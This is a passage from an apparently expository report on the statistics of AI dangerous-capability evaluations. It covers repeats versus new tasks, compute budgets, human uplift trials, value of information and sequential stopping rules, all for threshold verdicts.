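More data of the same kind helps only with the first two. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more test items, prompts and repeats shrinks the random variation within a test design. Choices the evaluator holds fixed, such as the scoring method, affect every run in the same way, so their effect shrinks only if the evaluator averages over several designs. Limits on computing power and the use of harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks are usually fixed choices of this kind.

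### Repeats or new tasks

If a model attempts each of *k* tasks *r* times, the variance of its score (the square of the standard error) is

Variance = (*B* + *W*/*r*) / *k*

where *B* is the variance of the success rate from one task to another and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these the data variance and the prediction variance. More repeats shrink only the *W* term, whereas more tasks shrink both.

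In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the two terms for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model either always solved or always failed a problem in about 80% of cases, so repeats had little variation to average out. For the median model, about 74% of the variance of a single run came from differences between problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed that model's error bars by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%.

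These figures matter for the variant of the running example in which the 100 runs were 5 attempts at each of 20 tasks. If 74% of the variance comes from differences between tasks, the standard error is 10 points instead of 5, so the 100 runs give only about as much information as 25 independent ones. At a score of 42%, the crossing probability is then 21%, and the developer should apply the safeguards. The table shows three ways to use another 100 runs.

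| Use of the extra runs | New standard error (points) | Value (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 more attempts at each of the same 20 tasks | 9.8 | 0.00 |
| 5 attempts at each of 20 new tasks | 7.1 | 0.19 |
| 1 attempt at each of 100 new tasks | 4.5 | 0.44 |

Repeating the old tasks has almost no chance of changing the verdict. The same number of runs on 100 new tasks would clear the model about half the time.

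New tasks cost more than new runs, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of repeats that makes the score most precise for a given budget:

Best *r* = √[(*W*/*B*) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)]

For the median model, *W*/*B* is about 0.34. Two attempts per task are then best if a new task costs about 12 times as much as a run, and five are best if it costs about 73 times as much. An evaluator also needs at least two attempts at some tasks to estimate *W* and *B*, and Zhou and colleagues found that two or three were enough.

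*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends repeated answers as one way to reduce variance. They may help more on some tests than they did here, where the programming problems were mostly either easy or very hard for a given model and most of the models ran at a setting that makes answers less random than usual. Agents that work through many steps might vary more, although one recent data set suggests otherwise. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 of them every time, solved 10 every time, and had mixed results on only 35. Variation between attempts accounted for 34% of the variance that the usual binomial formula predicts.

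All this assumes that the 20 tasks are a sample from a larger set. If the developer has defined the threshold as 50% on exactly these 20 tasks, only run-to-run noise contributes to the standard error, which is then 2.5 points. The decision limit is 45.8%, and the model at 42% passes comfortably. But the uncertainty about task choice is now part of the gap between the test and the real world, which the standard error doesn't measure. A developer who wants a favourable verdict has a reason to prefer the narrow definition, so the threshold should specify the wider set of tasks it stands for.

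### Larger compute budgets

Most evaluations of AI agents stop an attempt once the model has used a fixed number of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that these limits can make newer agents seem much less capable than they are.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates each model's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person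 would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The benefit varies greatly between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The models could submit several answers and summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up. For five of the benchmarks, the study compares scores at the usual token budget and a larger one.

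| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

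The two large gains are rough averages of results that varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. In half the attempts, the testers told the model whether each answer was right, which an attacker couldn't always find out. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

A gain of 12 points would raise the model's score in the running example from 42% to 54%. Repeating the low-budget test would then do harm, as repeating any test with weak elicitation does, because more runs shrink the guard band without correcting the score. After 400 runs with a score of 42%, the developer would clear a model that is over the threshold.

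Counting a task as solved if any of several short attempts succeeds doesn't always fix the problem. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. The ten short attempts did better above about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 million or more on SWE-Bench Pro. The SWE-Bench Pro threshold is higher because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress.

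A developer can get some warning from its existing runs by noting how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task. Suppose the model solved 42% of tasks within the token limit, but only 39% within half of it. Doubling the budget added 3 points, equivalent to 10 points for a tenfold increase. If that trend continued, ten times the budget would bring the model to 52%. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when it is below 1 point per tenfold increase. All ten models they examined on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens.

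The true score is therefore a single number only if the threshold specifies a compute budget. The budget should reflect what an attacker could afford, and it may need to rise as tokens get cheaper. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a model stops solving new tasks.

### When the budget can't cover the hardest tasks

Long tasks are the most expensive to run, so an evaluator short of money is tempted to leave them out. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how gaps in testing affect the chance of noticing that AI systems have crossed a threshold. In their model, danger is measured from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and systems become more dangerous over time. A test can miss a danger but can't raise a false alarm, and the evaluator estimates danger as the highest level that any test has demonstrated.

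Each level of danger has a detection rate, which is higher when the tests there are better. The probability that the evaluator never notices the crossing is

Chance of missing it = e^(−*A*)

where *A* is the detection rate added up over all levels from the threshold to 10. With a rate of 0.5 throughout, *A* is 2.5 and the chance is about 8%. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody has paid for harder tests, *A* falls to 0.9 and the chance rises to about 40%. Tests four times as sensitive below level 6 would bring it back to about 9%.

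Tests for dangers well above the threshold can therefore catch a crossing that earlier tests missed. But when Bova and colleagues moved nearly all the testing to those higher levels, the evaluator badly underestimated the danger as systems approached the threshold. They recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests for more severe dangers. The percentages are illustrative, since they didn't fit the model to real evaluations and explain that detection rates are hard to infer from published results.

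The damage from missing tasks also depends on how the evaluator turns results into a verdict. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated evaluations every three months from 2025 to 2030. The simulation assumed that AI systems' time horizons double about every seven months and that the cost of a task doubles when its length doubles. A full evaluation covered tasks that a model would solve between 10% and 90% of the time. When the budget fell short, the simulated evaluator dropped the hardest tasks first. The threshold was a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days.

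One estimator fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating a model's chance of success to task length, and read the time horizon from it. It detected the crossing promptly even after large budget cuts. The other added up success rates, giving more weight to harder tasks, much as evaluators do when they set a pass mark on a benchmark. It worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less, it detected the crossing late and was more likely to miss it entirely.

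The comparison favours the logistic curve, because the simulation used logistic curves to generate the results. Real models may fail on long tasks in ways that their performance on shorter ones doesn't predict. The curve is also unlikely to correct results distorted by a token limit. It can extrapolate to a task that nobody ran, but an attempt cut off early usually counts as a failure and lowers the estimate. If money is short, it may therefore be better to run fewer long tasks with adequate token limits than to run all of them with inadequate ones.

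### Trials with people

A trial with human participants most directly addresses the gap between tests and real-world harm. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 gives three reasons why it is hard to judge from a model's biology scores how much the model would help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on know-how matters, and the test tasks are only stand-ins for the dangerous ones.

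The gap can be large. In a study by the research group Scale Labs, novices with access to language models did better on screen-based biology tasks than both novices with only the internet and experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question in a laboratory. The research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants spent eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

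Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% of the group without it. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit). The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, so the trial is weak evidence about determined attackers with better tools.

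Even so, the result changed expert opinion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk converged to a notably narrower range after forecasters saw the result and one another's estimates. The forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit from AI.

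### The value of resolving one source alone

To compare these tests, a developer can calculate what it would be worth to remove one source of uncertainty completely while leaving the others as they are. Health economists call this the expected value of partial perfect information:

Value of resolving a source = expected loss of the best verdict now − average expected loss of the best verdict after learning that source's effect

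The calculation is the same as for a batch of runs, except that the result completely resolves one source of uncertainty. This gives the maximum value of any test that addresses only that source. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, which compares chemical toxicity tests, notes that even a perfect toxicity test would not reduce uncertainty about people's exposure to the chemical. Analysts also use the measure to rank research topics. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* found that the most important uncertainty about a programme to improve students' health habits was its effect on physical activity, followed by how many non-smokers would take up smoking without it.

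For the running example, assume that the 100 runs were single attempts at 100 different tasks, with the same split between the two kinds of sampling error as for Zhou's median model. The 42% already includes the developer's best guess at the effect of limited effort, but that guess has a standard deviation of 6 points. The developer's estimate that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50% has a standard deviation of 8 points. Both standard deviations are invented. Together, the four sources of uncertainty give a standard deviation of 11.2 points and a 24% probability that the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, so the developer should apply them.

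| Source resolved | Ideal test | Standard deviation (points) | Value (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run noise | Unlimited repeats | 2.5 | 0.00 |
| Run-to-run noise and choice of tasks | Unlimited new tasks | 5 | 0.01 |
| Effort | Much larger compute budgets | 6 | 0.04 |
| Gap between test and real world | A perfect human trial | 8 | 0.16 |
| Effort and gap together | Both of the above | 10 | 0.41 |
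| Everything | All of the above | 11.2 | 0.76 |

When sampling error was the only uncertainty, 100 runs on new tasks were worth 0.57 units. With the other sources of uncertainty included, even an unlimited number would be worth only 0.01, because the developer would still be too unsure about those sources to clear the model. Larger compute budgets and a human trial are worth about twice as much together as the sum of their separate values, since either one alone usually leaves too much doubt to clear the model. A developer who assesses tests one at a time can therefore reject a combination that is worth running.

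The ranking depends on the capability. For hacking, the test tasks can closely resemble a real attack, so the uncertainty about the gap may be smaller. If it were 2 points instead of 8, larger compute budgets would be worth 0.31 units and new tasks 0.17, while repeats and a human trial would each be worth less than 0.01.

Real tests are worth less than these ceilings. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that worked with Active Site on the laboratory trial, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million. If one unit is worth $10 million, a perfect trial in the first version of the example would be worth about $1.6 million, and one that only halved the variance of the gap would be worth about $300,000. Neither would justify its cost for this verdict alone. The case for a trial is stronger if several developers share the cost or if it covers several models, since METR says that adding another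 model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

Anthropic's risk report describes a sensible way to ration such trials. The company already applies stronger safeguards to any model that automated tests indicate is at least roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4. It reserves the more expensive trials for less capable models, where it's unclear whether those safeguards are necessary. A trial of the most capable model would be less likely to change the decision.

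### Tests that finish too late

As the month-long batch of runs showed, a slow test loses value because it can improve a verdict only for the time the verdict has left to apply. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* separates two kinds of delay in medical trials. The time needed for follow-up and analysis doesn't depend on the number of patients, but recruitment takes longer for a larger trial. If doctors also put off a treatment decision until the trial ends, the wait reduces the trial's net benefit further, so fewer trials are worth running and the best size for those trials is smaller.

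Delay affects the best size for a batch of evaluation runs in the same way. If a verdict stands for 26 weeks, preparation and analysis take 2 weeks, and experts can grade 50 runs a week, then a batch of 100 runs takes 4 weeks and keeps 22/26 of its value, while a batch of 200 takes 6 weeks and keeps 20/26. The two batches had almost the same net benefit without delay, at 0.47 and 0.48 units. Delay lowers these to 0.38 for 100 runs and 0.32 for 200, so the smaller batch is clearly better.

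Human trials lose much more of their value to delay. Active Site's participants spent 8 weeks in the laboratory, so even with instant analysis a perfect trial would keep only 18/26 of its value, or 0.11 units. In practice, the trial began in June 2025 and the paper appeared nearly eight months later, in February 2026. A result that arrives after 26 weeks is worth nothing for the original verdict. METR says the trial also took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

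The question may also have changed by then. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to help settle whether its models had crossed its threshold for biological risk. In February 2026 it wrote that the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish (Anthropic, 2026). Its most capable model was then Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the Active Site trial had begun with Opus 4.

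Success rates from an old trial soon go out of date, but the relationship it shows between benchmark scores and laboratory success may last longer, so the trial could still help in assessing newer models. That relationship will also change eventually, as people get better at using AI and developers build new tools around it. METR proposes running trials about every six months to check how well quick benchmarks predict real-world help, and using the benchmarks to assess each new model in between. The proposal depends on being able to tighten safeguards after release, which METR acknowledges isn't possible for a model the developer can't withdraw.

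## When to stop testing

An automated evaluation produces results run by run, rather than all at the end like an eight-week laboratory trial, so a developer can look at the results so far and stop once further runs aren't worth their cost. To do this reliably, the developer needs a stopping rule, fixed in advance, that determines after each result whether to continue testing. The best-known such rule dates from the Second World War.

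### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The US Navy compared two projectile designs in paired firings to find out which was better. The standard method was to fix the number of firings beforehand, say 1,000, and declare a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. In Milton Friedman's account, quoted in QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Navy captain Garret Schuyler objected that a seasoned ordnance officer would often know the answer after a few hundred rounds. Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis couldn't fully solve the problem, so they took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald published his solution, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

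An evaluator would use it on a model as follows:

1. Choose two success rates to tell apart, one on each side of the threshold. Here they are 40% and 60%.
2. Choose the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, α, and of false clearances, β. Here both are 5%.
3. After each run, calculate the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far if the true score is 60%, divided by their probability if it is 40%.
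4. Treat the threshold as crossed if the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α, which is 19. Clear the model if the ratio is at most β/(1 − α), which is 1/19. Otherwise, do another run.

Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides it by 1.5. The ratio therefore depends only on the difference between the numbers of successes and failures. A lead of 7 successes gives a ratio of 17, which is not quite enough to stop, and a lead of 8 gives 25.6. The evaluator stops when either successes or failures lead by 8.

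For tests like this one, in which every result moves the ratio by the same factor, the lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) derive the exact error rate:

Error rate = 1 / (1 + 1.5⁸) ≈ 3.8%

The average number of runs follows from Wald's identity, under which the average final lead equals the average change in the lead per run multiplied by the average number of runs. For a model with a true score of 40%, the lead of failures grows by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per run. The test ends with failures 8 ahead 96.2% of the time and successes 8 ahead the rest of the time, so the average final lead is 7.4. Dividing by 0.2 gives an average of 37 runs, and the average is the same for a model with a true score of 60%. At exactly 50%, the lead doesn't change on average, and the test takes an average of 8² = 64 runs.

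A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 76 for the same error rate. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer runs on average at either of the two chosen success rates, but their theorem doesn't cover success rates in between. If the evaluator required a lead of 12, the error rate would be below 0.8%, but a model with a 50% success rate would take 144 runs on average, slightly more than the roughly 141 a fixed test would need.

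Some tests also run much longer than average. With a lead of 8, the test runs past 76 about 8% of the time for a model at 40% or 60%, and 29% of the time for a model at 50%. The test has no maximum length, so an evaluator with a budget has to add one.

The limits don't have to be symmetrical. If the evaluator accepts false alarms 10% of the time but false clearances only 0.5% of the time, then under the formulas testing stops when successes are 6 ahead or failures are 13 ahead. A model that succeeds 60% of the time then takes about 30 runs on average, and one that succeeds 40% of the time takes about 57, because clearance requires much more evidence.

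For a capability threshold, the test's main weakness is that it controls errors only at the two chosen rates. With a lead of 8, a model with a true score of 51% is cleared 42% of the time. In the running example, 42 successes and 58 failures give a likelihood ratio of about 660 to 1 in favour of 40%, so someone who thought the true score could only be 40% or 60% would clear the model with great confidence. The crossing probability is much higher, at 5.5%, because it allows for true scores of 51% or 52%.

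### Working backwards from the last run

Wald's test starts from error rates that someone has to choose. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, started from the cost of taking the wrong action and the cost of collecting more data. After each result, the developer can clear the model, treat the threshold as crossed, or pay for another run. The expected loss of the best plan is the smallest of these three figures:

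- the expected loss of clearing now
- the expected loss of treating the threshold as crossed now
- the cost of one run, plus the average expected loss of the best plan after it

The last figure depends on what the developer would do later, so the calculation has to start with the final decision and work backward. The statistician Herman Chernoff explains that this backward argument works because a decision in the distant future has almost no effect on the value of the plan today. He calls the argument essentially the origin of dynamic programming, the general method for planning a sequence of decisions.

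In an example small enough to work by hand, the developer starts afresh with a flat prior and can afford at most 10 runs. Each run costs 0.02 units, or $200,000 in the earlier dollar example, so it might be a long exercise under expert supervision. The losses are still 20 units for a false clearance and 1 for a false alarm.

Suppose the model has succeeded in 2 of the first 9 runs. The crossing probability is 5.5%, so the better verdict is to treat the threshold as crossed, with an expected loss of 0.945. With a flat prior, the chance that the next run succeeds is (successes + 1)/(runs + 2), or 3/11. A success would leave the verdict unchanged, with an expected loss of 0.887. A failure would lower the crossing probability to 3.3%, and the developer would clear the model, with an expected loss of 0.654.

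Expected loss of going on = 0.02 + (3/11 × 0.887) + (8/11 × 0.654) ≈ 0.738

That is less than 0.945, so the tenth run is worth doing. With 1 or 3 successes in 9 runs, the tenth run could not change the verdict, so the developer should stop.

The developer can now work back one step, to 1 success in 8 runs, where clearing the model has an expected loss of 0.391. If the developer does another run, there is a 20% chance of a success, which leads to the case above with an expected loss of 0.738, and an 80% chance of a failure, which leads to clearance with an expected loss of 0.215. The weighted average plus the cost of the run is 0.339, which is less than 0.391. The developer should therefore do another run, even though the crossing probability is only 2.0%, well below the break-even 4.8%. Repeating this calculation back to the start gives the whole plan.

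| Runs so far | Clear | Continue | Treat as crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | always | – |
| 1 | – | 0 successes | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | – | 0 or 1 | 2 or more |
| 6 | – | 0 to 2 | 3 or more |
| 7 or 8 | 0 | 1 or 2 | 3 or more |
| 9 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| 10 | 0 to 2 | – | 3 or more |

After 6 runs, the developer keeps testing if the score is anywhere from 0 to 33%. After 8 runs the range is 13% to 25%, and after 9 runs only a score of 22% justifies another run. The range narrows toward the decision limit because fewer runs remain that could change the verdict.

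The plan takes 3.7 runs on average and has a total expected loss of 0.395 units, compared with 0.5 for deciding without any test. The best fixed test of up to 10 runs uses 8 and lowers the expected loss only to 0.488, including the cost of testing. Most of the plan's benefit therefore comes from being able to stop early.

Only future costs matter in deciding whether to keep testing. *The sequential probability ratio test* points out that the money for earlier observations is already spent, and the next one may still be worth taking. A developer that has spent more than it intended shouldn't stop for that reason alone, or continue in order to justify the expense.

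QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* shows how this method relates to Wald's. If only two success rates are possible and the number of runs is unlimited, the rule that minimizes expected loss is a sequential probability ratio test with fixed limits. If any success rate is possible, the limits move closer together even without a fixed budget, because each extra run shifts the estimate less than the one before. Chernoff and Ray (1965), in *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan*, calculated the best limits for an industrial inspection problem and compared them with simpler straight-line limits.

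QuantEcon also gives a cost per run above which no testing is worthwhile, whatever the evidence so far. This limit is the product of the two losses divided by their sum, which in the example is 20/21, or about 0.95 units.

### Stopping in the running example

In the running example, the model has 42 successes in 100 runs, and each further run costs 0.001 units. The best single batch has about 160 runs and a net benefit of 0.49 units. Suppose the developer instead does 100 more runs, checks the pooled score, and then decides whether to do another 100. The second batch is worth its cost only if the pooled score is between about 42.5% and 47%, which happens 36% of the time. This plan takes 136 runs on average and has a net benefit of about 0.53 units.

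The range in which another batch of 100 is worth running has narrowed here too. It was about 39% to 47% after the first 100 runs, and is little more than half as wide after 200.

Checking after every run would improve the plan slightly more, but it often isn't practical. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* notes that a sequential test makes sense only if results arrive without too much delay. If experts need a week to grade a batch, the developer can either wait a week at each check or start runs it may not need. Checking after each batch of 50 or 100 runs gives much of the benefit with fewer interruptions.

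A developer committed to a fixed batch can also stop once the remaining runs can't change the verdict. The example's 100-run test clears a model with 41 successes or fewer, so testing can stop at the 42nd success or the 59th failure. A model with a true score of 60% gets its 42nd success after about 70 runs on average. Stopping this way needs no statistical correction because the verdict is the same as it would have been after 100 runs. *Sequential Stopping Rules for Fixed-Sample Acceptance Tests* derives rules for stopping such tests when the outcome is still open but the remaining runs aren't worth waiting for, including when results arrive late.

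### Stopping with the question unresolved

In the small grid, a model with 2 successes in 5 runs has a 34% probability of being above the threshold. Treating the threshold as crossed has an expected loss of 0.656 units, while further testing has an expected loss of 0.665, including the loss assigned to the runs. The best rule is therefore to stop and apply the safeguards, even though the model is probably below the threshold. After a success on the first run, the developer should also stop and treat the threshold as crossed, with a one-in-four chance of a false alarm.

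This happens because the loss from a false alarm is at most 1 unit, and from these positions the developer would need a long run of failures to justify clearing the model. Such a run is too unlikely to make further testing worthwhile.

Even after 10,000 runs, the standard error is half a percentage point, so a model with a true score of 49.9% will probably still be too close to the threshold to clear. Those runs would add 10 units of loss, ten times the loss from the false alarm they were supposed to prevent. A developer that tests until the question is settled has no limit on how much testing it might do on such a model. After a rule ends testing, the developer must still act, and its options depend on whether the procedure allows an inconclusive verdict.

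### Retesting until a pass

Suppose a test gives a model that belongs above the threshold a 5% chance of passing. The model fails, so the developer discards the result and runs the whole test again, and keeps going until the model passes or has failed ten times. The chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Each test still has a 5% error rate on its own, but someone who sees only the passing result cannot tell that the whole procedure has a 40% error rate. For a model just over the threshold, the expected loss from a false clearance rises from 1 unit with one test to 8 units with ten.

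Using only the latest batch can understate the crossing probability. If the first nine batches of 100 runs averaged 50% and the tenth scored 41%, the tenth alone gives a crossing probability of 3.6%, so the developer clears the model. Pooling all 1,000 runs gives a score of 49.1% and a crossing probability of 28%.

Retesting is sometimes legitimate, for example when a server crashes halfway through or the software that connects the model to its tools has a bug. But people look much harder for bugs after a result they dislike. A developer can reduce this bias by listing in advance the faults that would invalidate a batch, applying the list to every batch whatever its score, and publishing the results of the batches it threw out. It is harder to know what to do when the developer has changed the model between attempts. The earlier runs came from a slightly different model, but if the change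 was too small to affect the capability, they are still good evidence, and ignoring them has nearly the same effect as discarding runs of an unchanged model.

### Repeated looks at the same data

Checking too often can increase the error rate even if the developer keeps all the data. Suppose a developer checks after every 100 runs, up to 1,000, and clears the model the first time its pooled score is at least 1.645 standard errors below the threshold. A model exactly on the threshold has a 5% chance of passing at any one check, but about a 17% chance over all ten. With no limit on the number of checks, it would be certain to pass eventually.

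Frequentist statisticians, who judge a procedure by how often it would err over many repetitions, therefore require a stricter limit at each check. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses Stuart Pocock's method, which applies the same stricter multiplier at every check to keep the overall error rate at the chosen level. For ten checks and a 5% error limit, the multiplier is about 2.27 standard errors instead of 1.645. At the first check, the developer would clear a model only if it scored 38.6% or less, instead of 41.8% or less. Pocock's method requires the developer to fix the number of checks beforehand, but Wald's test does not, because its limits already allow for a check after every run.

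Bayesians see no need for a correction. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, cites the stopping rule principle: the posterior depends only on the prior and the probability of the data, so it is valid whatever rule ended the data collection. If a model has 84 successes in 200 runs, its crossing probability is 1.2% whether the developer planned 200 runs or stopped there because it liked the score. If the prior is right and the developer clears models only when their crossing probability is below 4.8%, fewer than 4.8% of the models it clears will be above the threshold, however often it checked the results.

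These claims are compatible. The Bayesian guarantee is an average over all the models that are plausible under the prior, and few of them lie almost exactly on the threshold. The frequentist guarantee applies to any model at or above the threshold, including the worst case, a model barely over it. Ten uncorrected checks give such a model an average loss of about 3.4 units, compared with about 1 unit for a single check.

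The disagreement matters less if the developer uses the full loss-based plan. A developer who stops as soon as the crossing probability falls below the break-even level ignores the option of another run, which is often worth taking at that point. In the small grid, the plan clears a model after 7 runs only at a crossing probability of 0.4%, after 9 runs at 1.1%, and after 10 runs at 3.3%, so it is strictest early on even without a correction for repeated looks. A model exactly on the threshold passes 4.0% of the time under this plan and 5.5% under a fixed test of 10 runs. This result won't hold for every prior and price, but a developer can check it by simulating its own stopping rule on a model at the threshold and publishing the pass rate. Bayesians can treat that rate as a check on the prior and frequentists as the error rate.

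Neither school defends discarding data. A Bayesian posterior has to include every relevant result, and a frequentist error rate has to count every attempt.

### Savings on real benchmarks

Arviv and colleagues, at IBM Research, tested sequential stopping on existing results from 206 models that process both images and text. Their benchmark combined six datasets with about 14,400 questions in total. They started with 100 questions from each dataset, added batches of 100, and used Pocock's method to adjust the statistics for repeated looks. They describe six reasons to stop:

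- the difference between two models is statistically significant
- two models are so similar that the difference doesn't matter
- the score is precise enough
- the score is clearly above or below a threshold
- a worthwhile difference has become unlikely
- further questions add too little precision

Testing used 20% of the questions when it stopped at a 95% interval of 2.5 points either side of the score, and about half when it stopped at 1.5 points. In comparisons of 1,000 pairs of models, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the questions if the two models differed by more than 2 points, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark.

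The adaptive method distinguished 76% of pairs with 95% confidence, whereas a fixed sample of 1,200 questions distinguished 55%. This comparison overstates the adaptive method's advantage, because that method could continue to all 14,400 questions when a pair was close. The more useful finding is that someone using the fixed sample wouldn't have known which comparisons needed more data.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, reports that sequential methods may need almost the full benchmark when models have similar scores. The survey adds that testing in stages can take longer overall, even with fewer runs, and that other people need complete logs to reproduce the result. The same difficulty arises when a model is close to a capability threshold. The large average savings come mostly from easy cases, so a developer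 shouldn't plan on them when it already expects a close result.

The UK AI Security Institute's tool, optstop, focuses on precision. For each task and group of tasks, it monitors the credible interval, the range that contains the true score with a given probability under the posterior. It stops testing when the interval is narrow enough. It also stops when the interval is barely shrinking, so that a noisy group doesn't use up the budget for little gain.

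Pilditch tested optstop on three kinds of score (pass or fail, ratings on a scale, and continuous scores) at low, medium and high levels of performance. Each of the nine combinations had about 200 tasks, with 10 attempts at each. Pilditch ran every attempt and recorded when optstop would have stopped, then compared the score at that point with the full score. Stopping when the 97% interval was less than 5 points wide would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97%. The early score differed from the full score by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most.

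For pass-or-fail scores, as in the running example, the savings were 59% to 84%. They depend heavily on starting with 10 attempts at each task. Most repeats add little information, as Zhou and colleagues found with programming problems, so an evaluation with fewer attempts per task would save less. Agreement with the full run doesn't prove that either score is close to the true rate. In a separate simulation with moderate differences between tasks, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch stresses that the tool guarantees the interval's width, not its accuracy. A developer who turned such an interval into a crossing probability could be seriously overconfident.

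### A safeguard for rare successes

Early stopping is especially risky when a model succeeds very rarely. A string of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero, and the evaluator may stop just before a success that would have shown the ability. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit.

A simplified version with independent runs and a flat prior shows the safeguard's effect. Without the safeguard, testing can stop once the 97% interval is narrower than 5 percentage points, which takes about 68 failures in a row. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 50% chance of failing all 68 runs, in which case the evaluator would miss its ability. With the safeguard, the interval must be narrower than 1 point, which takes about 350 failures in a row and reduces the chance of missing the ability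 to about 3%.

The nine main settings didn't test this safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch examined it in a separate analysis. The 1% trigger is a default, and a developer should set it according to the threshold. If a 3% success rate on an attack would be dangerous, a model with an estimated rate of 2% also needs the extra caution, but the default trigger wouldn't provide it.

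AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests adopting the tool gradually. An evaluator can first apply it to a finished evaluation, then run it in the background of a new one without letting it stop anything, and switch on live stopping only if the savings and scores look right. The software records the reason for each stop. The evaluator must randomize the task order, because if the easy tasks come first, the early score will be too high. The evaluation framework that AISI uses doesn't randomize the order by default.

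### A precise score or a settled verdict

Pilditch distinguishes between stopping when an estimate is precise and stopping when the evidence favours one of two alternatives, and describes precision as the natural goal for an evaluator who wants to know how well a model performs. A threshold verdict is a choice between two actions, so it calls for the second rule. The table compares the number of runs needed for a 97% interval 5 points wide with the smallest number at which clearing the model becomes the better verdict. It assumes independent runs, a flat prior and the usual loss ratio of 20.

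| Measured score | Runs for a precise score | Runs needed to clear the model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 10 |
| 42% | 1,840 | 110 |
| 48% | 1,880 | 1,740 |
| 49% | 1,880 | 7,000 |

A rule based on precision takes almost no account of where the threshold is. Under such a rule, the developer would do more than 1,000 extra runs on a model at 20% that it could safely clear after a few dozen. With a model at 49%, the developer would stop at a crossing probability of 19%, having spent nearly 1.9 units without settling whether the model is over the threshold. Under a loss-based rule, the developer would stop testing that model much earlier and apply the safeguards, because clearing it would take runs costing about 7 units.

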